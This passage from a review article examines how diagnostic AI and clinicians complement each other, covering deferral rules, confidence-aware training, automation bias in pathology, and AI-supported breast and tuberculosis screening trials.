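The opposite risk arises when the model takes over the slides that the panel mostly got wrong. Little is lost at first, but a new scanner or stain could make the model less accurate, and nobody would be reading the slides to notice. Checking a random sample with antibody stains, which colour the tumour cells, would be better than asking pathologists to reread it at their usual pace, since they would probably miss the same tumours. Pathologists who never see such slides may also become worse at reading them.

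The time limit caused some of the panel's misses. Steiner, MacDonald and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Deep Learning Assistance on the Histopathologic Review of Lymph Nodes*, note that the CAMELYON16 panel found 38% of micrometastases on average, with individual results from 15% to 63%, compared with 89% for reading without a time limit. A model fitted to the average member of a hurried panel may not suit a particular pathologist, or the same pathologist when given more time.

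### When training in stages is good enough

The smaller gains for larger networks agree with the theory of Charusaie and colleagues, in which joint training adds less when the classifier is richer. They also tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with a simulated reviewer who knew five of the ten classes. The advantage of joint training shrank as they enlarged the classifier and kept the deferral rule the same size.

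In a second test, the simulated reviewer labelled only part of the data. When that part was small, staged training was more accurate than joint training, in line with the paper's theory. Joint training improved when the classifier was first trained on all the images, but it still did worse than staged training when reviewer labels were scarce. Pathology archives are likely to have the same shortage, so staged training is the sensible starting point. Joint training is worth trying if the model is small or the laboratory has collected many independent readings.

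A laboratory can also choose which slides to have read. Charusaie and colleagues propose a method that starts with candidate rules for predicting the reviewer's errors and keeps all those that fit the reviewer's answers so far. It asks the reviewer only about cases on which the remaining rules disagree, then uses the rules still left to predict the reviewer's errors on all the other cases. Halving the target error requires roughly four times as many reviewer answers when cases are chosen at random, but only a modest number of additional answers with this method.

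The proof assumes that one of the candidate rules predicts the reviewer's errors perfectly. This assumption does not hold for a pathologist who misses a tumour one day but would have found it the next. The only test of the method used artificial data.

### What pathologists do with a model's output

Wilder and colleagues' system looked up the answers that pathologists had recorded in CAMELYON16, and those pathologists never saw its output. Most studies of working pathologists test how they perform with assistance, usually from software that outlines suspicious areas.

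Steiner and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, tested a program called LYNA with six pathologists and 70 slides. Each pathologist read all the slides with and without LYNA, at least four weeks apart. With LYNA, they detected 91% of micrometastases instead of 83%, and their average time on those slides fell from about 117 seconds to 61. Their average time on slides without cancer fell from 137 seconds to 111. All six pathologists did better with LYNA than LYNA did alone, on both cancerous and healthy slides, so the teams showed complementarity.

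Nobody had trained LYNA on pathologists' errors. It complemented them because it was good at searching and they were good at rejecting its false alarms. LYNA outlined healthy tissue on several of the 24 cancer-free slides, and the pathologists dismissed all of these outlines. They were less reliable at accepting correct outlines. With LYNA's help, all six missed a larger metastasis that it had outlined with moderate confidence, though two of them had found it without assistance. LYNA marked at least one area on every slide with cancer, so the study could not show whether pathologists would overlook a tumour because LYNA had missed it.

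van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*, tested a commercial program on 190 specimens from patients under treatment in the Netherlands. They assigned specimens to assisted or unassisted reading by date rather than at random. Unassisted pathologists found 7 of 14 micrometastases, and assisted pathologists found 8 of 10. The software outlined tumour cells in 23 of all 24. In one of the two that assisted pathologists missed, the software had outlined the cells and the pathologist overlooked them.

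The software found 96% of micrometastases but still needed a human reviewer. It outlined about ten areas per slide, nearly all of them harmless structures such as blood vessels, which someone had to reject. By chance, the assisted group of patients had only 4 large metastases, compared with 13 in the other group. Assistance reduced the use of antibody stains per detected metastasis by 9% before adjustment for tumour size, a difference well within chance, and by 32% after it.

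This hospital's routine also produces the data needed for joint training. When a pathologist finds no cancer, the laboratory checks with an antibody stain, which reveals many of the pathologist's misses without a special study. Few other kinds of review expose the reviewer's errors so regularly.

#### Gains depend on what readers miss

More recent studies have tested similar tools on other cancers, and assistance has mostly improved accuracy more when pathologists made more errors without it. In *Evaluating the Performance of LYDIA* (2026), four pathologists read 105 slides, and assistance raised the share of metastases they detected from 77.3% to 87.3%. In a test of *DeepLNM* (2026) on 136 patients with colorectal cancer, junior pathologists improved from 95.0% to 97.3%, while one senior pathologist scored 100% with and without assistance.

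The two pathologists in *Deep learning-assisted detection of lymph node metastases in bladder cancer* (2026) were right about all 29 slides unaided, so assistance could not make them more accurate. The model found every metastasis but raised false alarms on 4 of the 10 healthy slides. The benefit was speed, as one pathologist's median time fell from 9 to 4.2 seconds.

Time savings also vary. In *Deep neural network trained on gigapixel images improves lymph node metastasis detection* (2022), six pathologists read 80 slides and their median time fell by 31.5%, although false alarms slowed some readings of healthy slides. But in *Region‐Based Segmentation of Lymph Node Metastases in Whole‐Slide Images of Colorectal Cancer* (2026), two experts who already needed only 15 and 25 seconds per slide saved 1 and 3 seconds, which was not statistically significant.

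*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (2026) provides a larger test in routine practice, following 1,613 cases at three English hospital centres. In one arrangement, pathologists saw the software's output only after making their own diagnosis. They then changed the diagnosis or the cancer's grade for 21 of 386 patients (5.4%), and for 5 of these the change might have affected treatment. Showing the output from the start saved time, with reports arriving 30 hours sooner on average at one centre. However, showing it from the start leaves no record of what the pathologist would have decided alone, so a laboratory that wants to track the errors its pathologists tend to make needs them to diagnose at least some cases before seeing the output.

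### Advice that is hard to check

A pathologist can easily check an outline around a suspected tumour by looking at the cells inside it, but a percentage is harder to check. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells, which matters because some genetic tests need a minimum proportion. The experts judged 20 images unaided, then judged them again two weeks later with a model's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The model was highly accurate on only about half of the images.

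With the model's help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. In their final estimates, the experts gave the model's number almost as much weight as their own earlier estimate. The weight they gave the model's number rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, and more experienced experts relied on the model less.

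Assistance reduced the average error, but pathologists who switched to agree with the model introduced more errors than they corrected at a threshold that affects treatment decisions. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. Of the 560 assisted estimates, 67 crossed that line to agree with the model. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, so they fail Campagner and colleagues' condition for improving on the unaided reviewer.

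Rosbach and colleagues describe the 38 harmful changes as an automation bias rate of 7%. This is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the model was right and over-reliance could do no harm, so the rate among cases where the model was wrong must be higher. Some of the changes may also have had nothing to do with the model, because people vary when they repeat a difficult estimate. No group repeated the task without assistance, so the study can't measure this variation or rule out that practice explains part of the overall improvement.

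Time pressure did not make harmful changes more frequent, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. The average error in these cases was larger under pressure (27.8 points compared with 19.4), but this is only suggestive because there were so few cases and the errors varied so much.

### Taking slides away from the pathologist

Under triage, the model decides some cases without the pathologist's usual assessment. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes triage rules for a system called PulmoFoundation in three settings: lung biopsies, slides examined during an operation, and antibody tests for five tumour markers. The model takes a case only if its score for a positive result is above a cutoff. To give the model as many cases as possible, the researchers choose the lowest cutoff at which at least 99% of the cases above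 it are true positives, or at least 95% for each antibody marker. Pathologists handle the rest as before.

This is a reject option applied to positive results, and it ignores the pathologists' accuracy. The rule limits the model's false alarms, but pathologists rarely raised false alarms on lymph-node slides and erred mainly by missing small tumours. If lung pathologists have a similar weakness, the rule will help only with tumours that the model scores above the cutoff. Tumours that are hard for both the model and the pathologist to detect stay with the pathologist, who gets no extra help. A rule that used recorded errors, as Wilder and colleagues' does, could instead pick out slides where the pathologist is likely to miss something and send them for an antibody stain.

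## Models trained for advice that people accept or reject

The pathologists who worked with LYNA made every final decision themselves, but nobody had trained LYNA to account for their behaviour. To train a model that way, a developer has to predict when a reviewer will take its advice.

In the paper that compared teamwork to doubles tennis, Bansal and colleagues base this prediction on the model's stated confidence. The reviewer sees that confidence before deciding whether to accept the recommendation or solve the case alone.

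### The accept-or-solve utility

The team gets a score, or utility, for each case. It gains 1 point for a correct decision, loses β points for a mistake, and loses λ points for the reviewer's effort when the reviewer solves the case.

| | Correct decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 1 | −β |
| Reviewer solves | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Bansal and colleagues assume that the reviewer solves every case with the same accuracy, a, and takes the model's stated confidence, q, at face value. Accepting is then worth q − (1 − q)β on average, and solving is worth a − (1 − a)β − λ. A rational reviewer accepts whenever

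q ≥ a − λ/(1 + β).

In the main experiments, the reviewer never errs (a = 1), a correct decision gains one point, a mistake loses one point (β = 1), and solving a case subtracts half a point (λ = 0.5). Solving therefore always scores 0.5, and the threshold for accepting a recommendation is 75% confidence. The reviewer accepts a recommendation with 90% confidence, which scores 0.8 on average, but solves the case if confidence is 60%, since accepting would score only 0.2 on average.

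Cases with confidence above the threshold form the accept region. The rest form the solve region, where the team's score depends on the reviewer alone. Because a is the same for every case, this training does not account for the reviewer's blind spots, which were central to Wilder and colleagues' method. It fits the model to the reviewer's willingness to accept advice.

The usual training loss, log-loss, does not distinguish between the two regions. The table compares the effect of raising the probability that a model gives to the true label of a yes-or-no case.

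| Probability of the true label | Fall in log-loss | Rise in team utility |
|---|---|---|
| from 0.05 to 0.15 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| from 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.17 | 0 |
| from 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The middle row lies in the solve region, where the improvement does not help the team. The first row is a confident mistake, which log-loss penalises far more heavily than anything else. A model trained on utility can therefore do worse on a few difficult cases if this lets it become confident and correct about many others.

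The flat solve region also makes training harder, much as the 0-1 loss does. Models that started from random weights gave low-confidence predictions in most cases and never improved, so Bansal and colleagues had to start from a model already trained with log-loss.

### Better expected scores, worse actual ones

They tested the method on two artificial datasets and four real ones, used to predict credit risk (German and FICO), reoffending, and hospital deaths (MIMIC). No people took part. The table shows the results for linear models, listing those from log-loss training first and those from utility training second. Expected utility is calculated from the model's predicted probabilities, while actual utility is calculated from whether each decision was right or wrong.

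| Dataset | Model accuracy | Expected utility | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 88.1% → 87.7% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| German | 75.4% → 73.9% | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| FICO | 72.9% → 48.2% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| Reoffending | 66.9% → 49.9% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Two moons (artificial) | 88.5% → 86.5% | 0.687 → 0.766 | 0.790 → 0.784 |
| Scenario 1 (artificial) | 85.8% → 69.3% | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |

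With linear models, expected utility rose on three of the four real datasets, but actual utility fell on all four. Only Scenario 1, which the researchers designed to illustrate their argument, showed a clear gain on both measures. With small neural networks, actual utility also fell on all four real datasets.

On FICO, the new model learned to give low-confidence predictions in every case, so the reviewer solved every case and scored 0.5. The reoffending model's scores of exactly 0.5 suggest the same outcome. The original models were more useful, since the reviewer scored 0.575 and 0.520 with their advice.

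Bansal and colleagues checked whether the training procedure caused the mismatch by searching exhaustively through linear models with two inputs. The mismatch remained, so they attribute it to the difference between the two measures. They also say that expected utility rewards calibrated confidence, but their formula penalizes it. Suppose a model is 80% confident and right 80% of the time. If the reviewer accepts its advice, the team's average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The formula gives 0.6 when the model is right and −0.6 when it is wrong, which averages 0.36. The model would score 0.5 if it reported low confidence, so that the reviewer solved the case, and 0.6 if it reported 100% confidence. The calibrated report scores lowest of the three, which may explain why some models became unsure about everything and others made more high-confidence predictions. Either change undermines the assumption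 that the reviewer can trust the stated confidence.

This problem doesn't undermine the idea that accuracy matters most where people accept advice, but these experiments don't show that training a model on that idea helps. Bansal and colleagues also warn that accepting every confident recommendation without further thought could be dangerous, because models sometimes fail in unexpected ways.

### How people responded to recommendations and explanations

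In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online to test whether explanations help reviewers decide when to accept advice. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved human accuracy, but in the studies the researchers reviewed, the model alone was more accurate than the person and model together. So they chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as people.

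Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). Some worked alone, while others saw the model's recommendation and confidence, with or without an explanation. Explanations for the reviews highlighted influential words or a telling phrase, and those for the LSAT questions were short written arguments.

People who saw the model's recommendations and confidence scores were more accurate than people or the model alone on all three tasks. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the model 84% and the team 89%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve the team's accuracy, even when an expert wrote them. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the recommended answer made people more likely to accept it whether or not it was right, so they became more accurate when the model was right and less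 accurate when it was wrong.

The researchers also tried explaining the two most likely answers whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with the model's uncertain recommendations less often, but overall accuracy did not improve. Rejecting bad advice helped only if they then found the right answer themselves. As one alternative, the researchers suggest showing evidence for each option without a recommendation.

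The gain over unaided people was about 20% on the LSAT but only about 2% on book reviews. Bansal, Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to a stronger correlation between the model's errors and people's errors on the book reviews. Few of the reviews were hard for people but easy for the model, so its advice could correct fewer of their mistakes. Shared errors don't fully explain the difference, because most people correctly judged most of the book reviews that the model got wrong. These obvious mistakes may have taught people to discount its advice. In a sample of participants' comments, 30% of those judging book reviews said they mostly ignored the model, compared with 11% on the LSAT.

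The comments also cast doubt on the accept-or-solve rule. The researchers analysed comments from 409 people, and only 24 described a confidence level above which they tended to accept the advice. Many used the recommendation as a starting point, or as a check after reaching their own answer.

### Training on the reviewer's confidence

A reviewer's confidence may be a better predictor than the model's of whether the reviewer accepts advice. Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, assume that people take advice only when their confidence in their own answer, C, is below some threshold. They train the model with log-loss, weighting each case by the probability that the threshold is above C. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the weight is 1 − C, so a case on which people are 90% confident counts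 a quarter as much as one on which they are 60% confident.

The researchers tested this on photographs of five easy objects and five dog breeds. In a pilot study, 206 people classified 500 of the images, and the researchers used agreement among these people as a proxy for their confidence. A network then predicted confidence for the remaining images. In the main experiment, 130 people each classified 18 images with advice from either a standard model or one trained with the weights.

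| | People alone (pilot) | Standard model alone | People with standard model | Weighted model alone | People with weighted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 86% | 82% | 63% | 86% |
| Dogs | 46% | 61% | 55% | 71% | 64% |
| All images | 66% | 73% | 68% | 67% | 75% |

This is good evidence for behaviour-aware training, because real people made the decisions and the researchers assigned the models at random. The weighted model was less accurate alone but raised team accuracy by seven points. People ignored most of its bad advice about objects and followed much of its better advice about dogs. The team also beat the standard model alone, though only by two points. However, the researchers had stopped training both models early, because a fully trained model would have left people little to add.

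In simulations, Mahmood and colleagues found that the weights helped most when the standard model was strong on the same cases as the reviewer. They also found that weighting by confidence worked better than weighting by accuracy when people misjudged their own ability. If a reviewer is sure of a wrong answer, the model's advice on that case is wasted, so the method gives that case little weight. It therefore helps least with weaknesses the reviewer is unaware of, which are the most dangerous if no one else checks the decision.

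Other experiments with real participants support the same conclusion. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) reports an online experiment in which people did better with its complementary recommendations than with ones designed to automate the decision. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024), software agents worked better with people when the agents were designed to account for both human behaviour and people's beliefs about the agent's intentions.

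### When useful disagreement costs trust

A model that concentrates on the reviewer's weak points will make more mistakes where the reviewer is strong. The reviewer can easily see these mistakes and may stop trusting the model altogether. Amin and colleagues studied this conflict by adding trust to the confidence rule. Their reviewer always ignores advice when confident. When unsure, the reviewer accepts it with probability r, which equals the share of confident cases on which the model and the reviewer agree. On the unsure cases, team accuracy is then

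r × the model's accuracy + (1 − r) × the reviewer's accuracy.

Suppose a reviewer is right on half of the cases they are unsure about, and accepts a model's advice on those cases as often as the model agrees with them on cases they are confident about. One model is right on 80% of the unsure cases but agrees with the reviewer on only 60% of the confident ones, so the team is right on 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68% of the unsure cases. A second model is right on only 72% of the unsure cases but agrees on 90% of the confident ones, so the team is right on about 70%. The second model is more useful despite being less accurate because the reviewer accepts its advice more often.

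Amin and colleagues prove that this trade-off gets steeper as a single model approaches the greatest agreement it can reach, provided that further agreement conflicts with accuracy on the unsure cases. Near that point, even a tiny gain in agreement means a large loss of accuracy. The same is true of almost any two conflicting goals, so the theorem is little help in judging how serious the conflict is in practice.

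One approach uses an ensemble of two models. The aligned model learns to predict the reviewer's own answers on cases where the reviewer is confident, and the complementary model learns the true answers on cases where the reviewer is unsure. For each case, the system shows the recommendation of whichever model is more confident, so it doesn't have to measure the reviewer's confidence when it gives advice.

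Under a second theorem, this shortcut lowers team accuracy by at most ε compared with a system that knows when the reviewer is confident. But the theorem's conditions come close to assuming this result. They require that the aligned model is always the more confident one when the reviewer is confident, and that wrongly choosing the aligned model when the reviewer is unsure lowers the chance of correct advice by at most ε.

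The third guarantee concerns the advantage of two models over one. If p is the share of confident cases and α the reviewer's accuracy on them, the ensemble's combined loss is lower than the best single model's by at least

(2α − 1) × μ × p(1 − p) × D²/2.

Here D is the distance between the two models' parameters, and μ measures how sharply the loss rises as a model moves away from its optimum. The gain is largest when the two kinds of case are equally common and need very different models. But the combined loss counts disagreement with the reviewer as an error, so the bound does not directly apply to team accuracy.

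Simulated college admissions showed the predicted patterns. Amin and colleagues' more realistic test, in which simulated people classified photographs of objects and dogs, also included the two specialised models and the ensemble.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained on the team's result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
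| Ensemble | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The ensemble produced the best team, but the ensemble alone would have been 7.5 points more accurate than that team. It was also far more accurate than any of the single models, all of which the researchers had stopped training early, so the comparison can't separate the effect of preserving trust from the effect of having a better model. The simulation also assumed that people lose trust in the way the rule describes, so it can't test whether they do.

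Evidence from experiments with people is mixed. In randomised experiments, Lu and Yin (2021), *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when people have no information about a model's performance, their reliance on it depends on how often it agrees with them on cases they feel confident about. This effect changed once they learned the model's overall accuracy. In the experiment by Mahmood and colleagues, the weighted model was wrong about 37% of the objects, yet people still used its advice on dogs. Their accuracy on dogs was 72% of the way from the pilot group's accuracy to the model's, compared with 60% for the standard model. The comparison is rough because the pilot group saw different images, but it shows no sign of the predicted loss of trust. Such a loss might take more than 18 images to develop.

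The simulation also leaves out a drawback of the aligned model, which learns to repeat the reviewer's confident answers, including the wrong ones. Under the assumed rule this does no harm, because the reviewer would have ignored a correction anyway. In a real organisation, a disagreement could prompt a second opinion or show a supervisor the reviewer's blind spot, and a model trained to agree would remove that signal.

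### Changing the displayed confidence or the available choices

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and change how it presents its advice. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, had people answer questions about paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes, then let them revise their answers after seeing advice. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants. People changed their answers only about half the time. The researchers used this data to train one network to predict whether a person would change their answer and another to predict by how much. They then used both networks to find the displayed confidence that would lead to the best final answers, without changing the recommended answer.

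The resulting advice sounded more confident than it should have. In new experiments with real people, it improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. Among British participants, the exaggerated confidence raised accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on cities compared with the original advice. But the advice was right about 90% of the paintings, while unaided people in the earlier study were right about 64%, so almost anything that made people follow it more would have helped. With a weaker model or a more skilled reviewer, the same exaggeration could increase over-reliance. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use.

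Higher displayed confidence doesn't always persuade people. In a lie-detection experiment in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people's ratings differed more from a low-accuracy model's accusations as its confidence rose. This may be partly arithmetic, because the gap widens even if people's ratings stay the same while the model's become more extreme.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes a system in which a model narrows the available actions and the person must choose from those left, rather than accept or reject a single recommendation. In a wildfire-fighting game with 1,600 participants, people using the system did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the model. They didn't have to judge when to trust a recommendation, but they couldn't choose an action that the model had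 wrongly excluded.

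## Breast and tuberculosis screening: deciding which scans a clinician reads

The methods described so far retrain a model, or change how it presents its advice, to suit the people who use it. A hospital that buys diagnostic software usually can't do either. Regulators may require a fixed version, and the manufacturer may not share the training data or the model's inner workings. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022) therefore introduces CoDoC, a system that leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and fits only the deferral rule to the clinicians. Based on the model's confidence score for a scan, CoDoC either accepts the model's decision or sends the scan to clinicians, who read it without the model's help.

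Unlike the jointly trained model for lymph-node slides, a locked model can't get better at the cases that clinicians find hard. CoDoC can therefore only use differences that already exist between the model's errors and the clinicians'.

### Finding the scores at which clinicians do better

CoDoC learns from a tuning set of past cases. Each case includes the model's score (from 0 to 1), the clinicians' reading, and the diagnosis confirmed by biopsy or, for tuberculosis, by a genetic test of sputum called Xpert. Learning to defer uses the same triples, but with the scan itself instead of the model's score. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, say that a few hundred examples are typically enough.

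The model answers "disease" if the score is above a threshold, θ. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who get this answer, and specificity is the share of people without it who get the all-clear. The developer picks a weight λ between 0 and 1, and CoDoC looks for the deferral rule that maximises

λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity.

An advantage function gives, for each score, the change in this total if clinicians rather than the model decide the scans with that score. Only scans on which the two disagree affect the total. Below θ the model clears everyone, so they disagree only on people whom clinicians would flag. The advantage is then λ times the share of all diseased people who have that score and whom clinicians flag, minus (1 − λ) times the corresponding share of all healthy people. Above θ the model flags everyone, so deferring raises the total when clinicians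 clear healthy people and lowers it when they clear diseased people.

Suppose a tuning set contains 200 women with breast cancer and 10,000 without, and λ is 0.5. In one band of scores just below θ, clinicians flagged 6 women with cancer and 150 without. Deferring these scans raises sensitivity by 3 percentage points and lowers specificity by 1.5, so it is worthwhile. In a lower band, clinicians flagged 1 woman with cancer and 200 without. Deferring those scans would raise sensitivity by only 0.5 points and lower specificity by 2, so the model should decide. The lower edge of the deferral region is the score between these two bands where the advantage crosses zero, and the upper edge is a second crossing above θ. The model clears scans below the region and flags those above it, and clinicians read the ones in between.

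Tuning sets may contain very few cancers, and one of the American sets had only 26. With so few, the raw advantage jumps at each cancer, and many pairs of thresholds do equally well on the tuning set but not on new patients. CoDoC therefore spreads each case over nearby scores, a technique called kernel density estimation, and finds the crossings on the resulting smooth curve. It uses a separate set of cases to choose the amount of smoothing. On the large British and tuberculosis datasets, searching directly for the best thresholds worked almost as well, but smoothing did better on the set with 26 cancers.

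### Results on past scans

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on records from screening programmes. Each pair of numbers in the table gives sensitivity and specificity as percentages. Where CoDoC has two pairs, the first comes from a version tuned for sensitivity and the second from one tuned for specificity.

| Scans and clinicians | Clinicians alone | Model alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, one reader | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 72.6 / 91.8 or 64.4 / 96.5 |
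| UK mammograms, double reading | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 95.1 or 68.3 / 96.9 |
| US mammograms, community centre | 50.0 / 88.0 | 48.3 / 86.3 | 56.9 / 87.5 or 50.0 / 91.2 |
| US mammograms, New York University | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |
| Tuberculosis, product 1 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 90.9 / 65.6 | 90.5 / 68.3 |
| Tuberculosis, product 2 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.5 / 62.5 | 89.3 / 64.2 |
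| Tuberculosis, product 3 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.2 / 67.7 |
| Tuberculosis, product 4 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 91.9 / 67.9 | 90.6 / 70.8 |
| Tuberculosis, product 5 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 92.8 / 69.1 | 91.8 / 71.7 |

The UK test set covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In Britain two readers interpret each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle the case. Announcing the published version of the study, Dvijotham and Cemgil reported that CoDoC cut false positives by 25% without missing any true positives, and cut the number of cases clinicians had to read by two thirds. The workload figure matches the preprint, where readings per case fall from 2.1 to 0.7, but the 25% figure does not. In the preprint's table, specificity rises from 96.1% to 96.9%, so false positives fall from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer, a reduction of about 20%, or at most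 23% allowing for rounding. The programme would recall 41 per 1,000 of all women for further tests instead of 48, a 15% reduction.

The preprint also describes CoDoC with a single reader as more accurate than double reading, at 15% of one reader's workload. Its specificity was slightly higher (96.5% against 96.1%), but its sensitivity was lower (64.4% against 67.6%), so it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. In their tests, the researchers counted a loss of up to 5 percentage points as no worse, which is generous for a screening programme.

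CoDoC roughly halved the number of readings at both American centres. The New York result looks the most impressive, but its test set contained only about 30 cancers. The records also counted a cancer only if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days. A woman whose cancer the radiologist missed would seldom have a biopsy that soon, so the data probably overstate the radiologists' sensitivity. Long follow-up makes this much less of a problem in the British data.

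The rule also worked for readers whose decisions it had not learned from. It improved sensitivity or specificity for every individual UK reader, by an average of 5.4 points for sensitivity and 0.9 points for specificity. CoDoC therefore seems to capture how a typical reader compares with the model, rather than the weaknesses of a particular reader. It also deferred more often for women over 70, although it had no information about age. The model had low specificity in this group, and CoDoC recovered much of the loss but did not outperform the reader.

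All these results come from simulations that reused old readings, which clinicians had made as part of a full caseload where most scans are plainly normal. With CoDoC, clinicians would mainly see scans with intermediate scores. The simulations assume that they would read these just as well, without the fatigue or change in habits that a harder workload might bring, and that they would not see the model's output.

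### Why two tuberculosis products gained nothing

The tuberculosis data came from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Radiologists and five commercial products had each judged from a chest X-ray whether the person needed an Xpert test. CoDoC improved specificity with the first three products and sent between a quarter and a third of the X-rays to a radiologist.

With products 4 and 5, specificity also rose by nearly 3 points, but sensitivity fell by about 1 point. A hospital could get much the same result by raising the product's own threshold, so deferral added nothing.

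Dvijotham and colleagues tested whether a better rule would have helped. They allowed CoDoC up to ten separate deferral regions and fitted it directly to the test cases, so that neither scarce data nor changes in the patient population could reduce its accuracy. The result is an upper limit for any rule that uses only the confidence score. For the two strongest products, this limit was barely above the accuracy of the product alone.

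Radiologists may have corrected some of these products' errors, but at almost any given score, handing over the X-rays would have spoiled about as many correct answers as it fixed wrong ones. A rule that knew in advance whether the radiologist or the software would be right could still have gained something, and so might one that also used the image or the patient's history. Before installing a deferral system, a hospital can run the same test on its own records to see whether deferring would help. Where the law requires a radiologist to check the software, the test can also show at which scores the radiologist is least likely to notice an error.

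### Dividing the work by risk score

Trials in working screening programmes have used simpler rules that don't account for where readers make mistakes. The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also helped the radiologists look for cancers, so the trial can't separate the effect of this help from that of assigning one or two readers by score.

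*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German PRAIM study, in which 119 radiologists chose when to use the AI software. The software tagged the least suspicious scans as normal, but radiologists still read them. For the most suspicious scans, it showed a "safety net" alert only if the radiologist had judged the scan normal.

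A trial in Córdoba, Spain, left low-risk scans to the software alone, as Allegretto reported in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

| | MASAI | PRAIM | Córdoba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 105,934 | 461,818 | 31,301 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with AI and without | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 | 7.3 and 6.3 |
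| Recalls per 1,000, with AI and without | about 21 and 19 | 37.4 and 38.3 | 55 and 48 |
| Change in radiologists' reading workload | −44% | not measured directly | −64% |

All three programmes found more cancers with AI, but a higher detection rate is not automatically a benefit, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused symptoms. The rate of interval cancers is a better measure of benefit. These are cancers found between a normal screening result and the next screening, either because the readers missed them at screening or because they grew quickly afterwards.

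In the MASAI trial, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Chance could easily explain this 12% difference (p = 0.41). The trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more and narrowly did so, since the data are compatible with a rise of up to 18%. Less human reading therefore did not lead to many more missed cancers.

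Sensitivity in MASAI rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with no change in specificity. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which appear before the next round. It rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including harmless ones. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000 women, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel takes the small, invasive tumours among the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit. This is plausible, since the next screening might have found them at a later stage, but slow-growing tumours that never cause harm also tend to be small.

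PRAIM is larger but harder to interpret. Some radiologists read the scans tagged as normal in the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the others. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the data. Before weighting, the AI group had 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women and the control group had 38.4. After weighting, the AI group had slightly fewer recalls than the control group, and the number of extra cancers found in the AI group rose from 0.4 to 1.0 per 1,000 women. The researchers' checks found little remaining bias, but a randomised trial needs no such correction. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive. Measuring the effect on interval cancers requires two to three years of follow-up.

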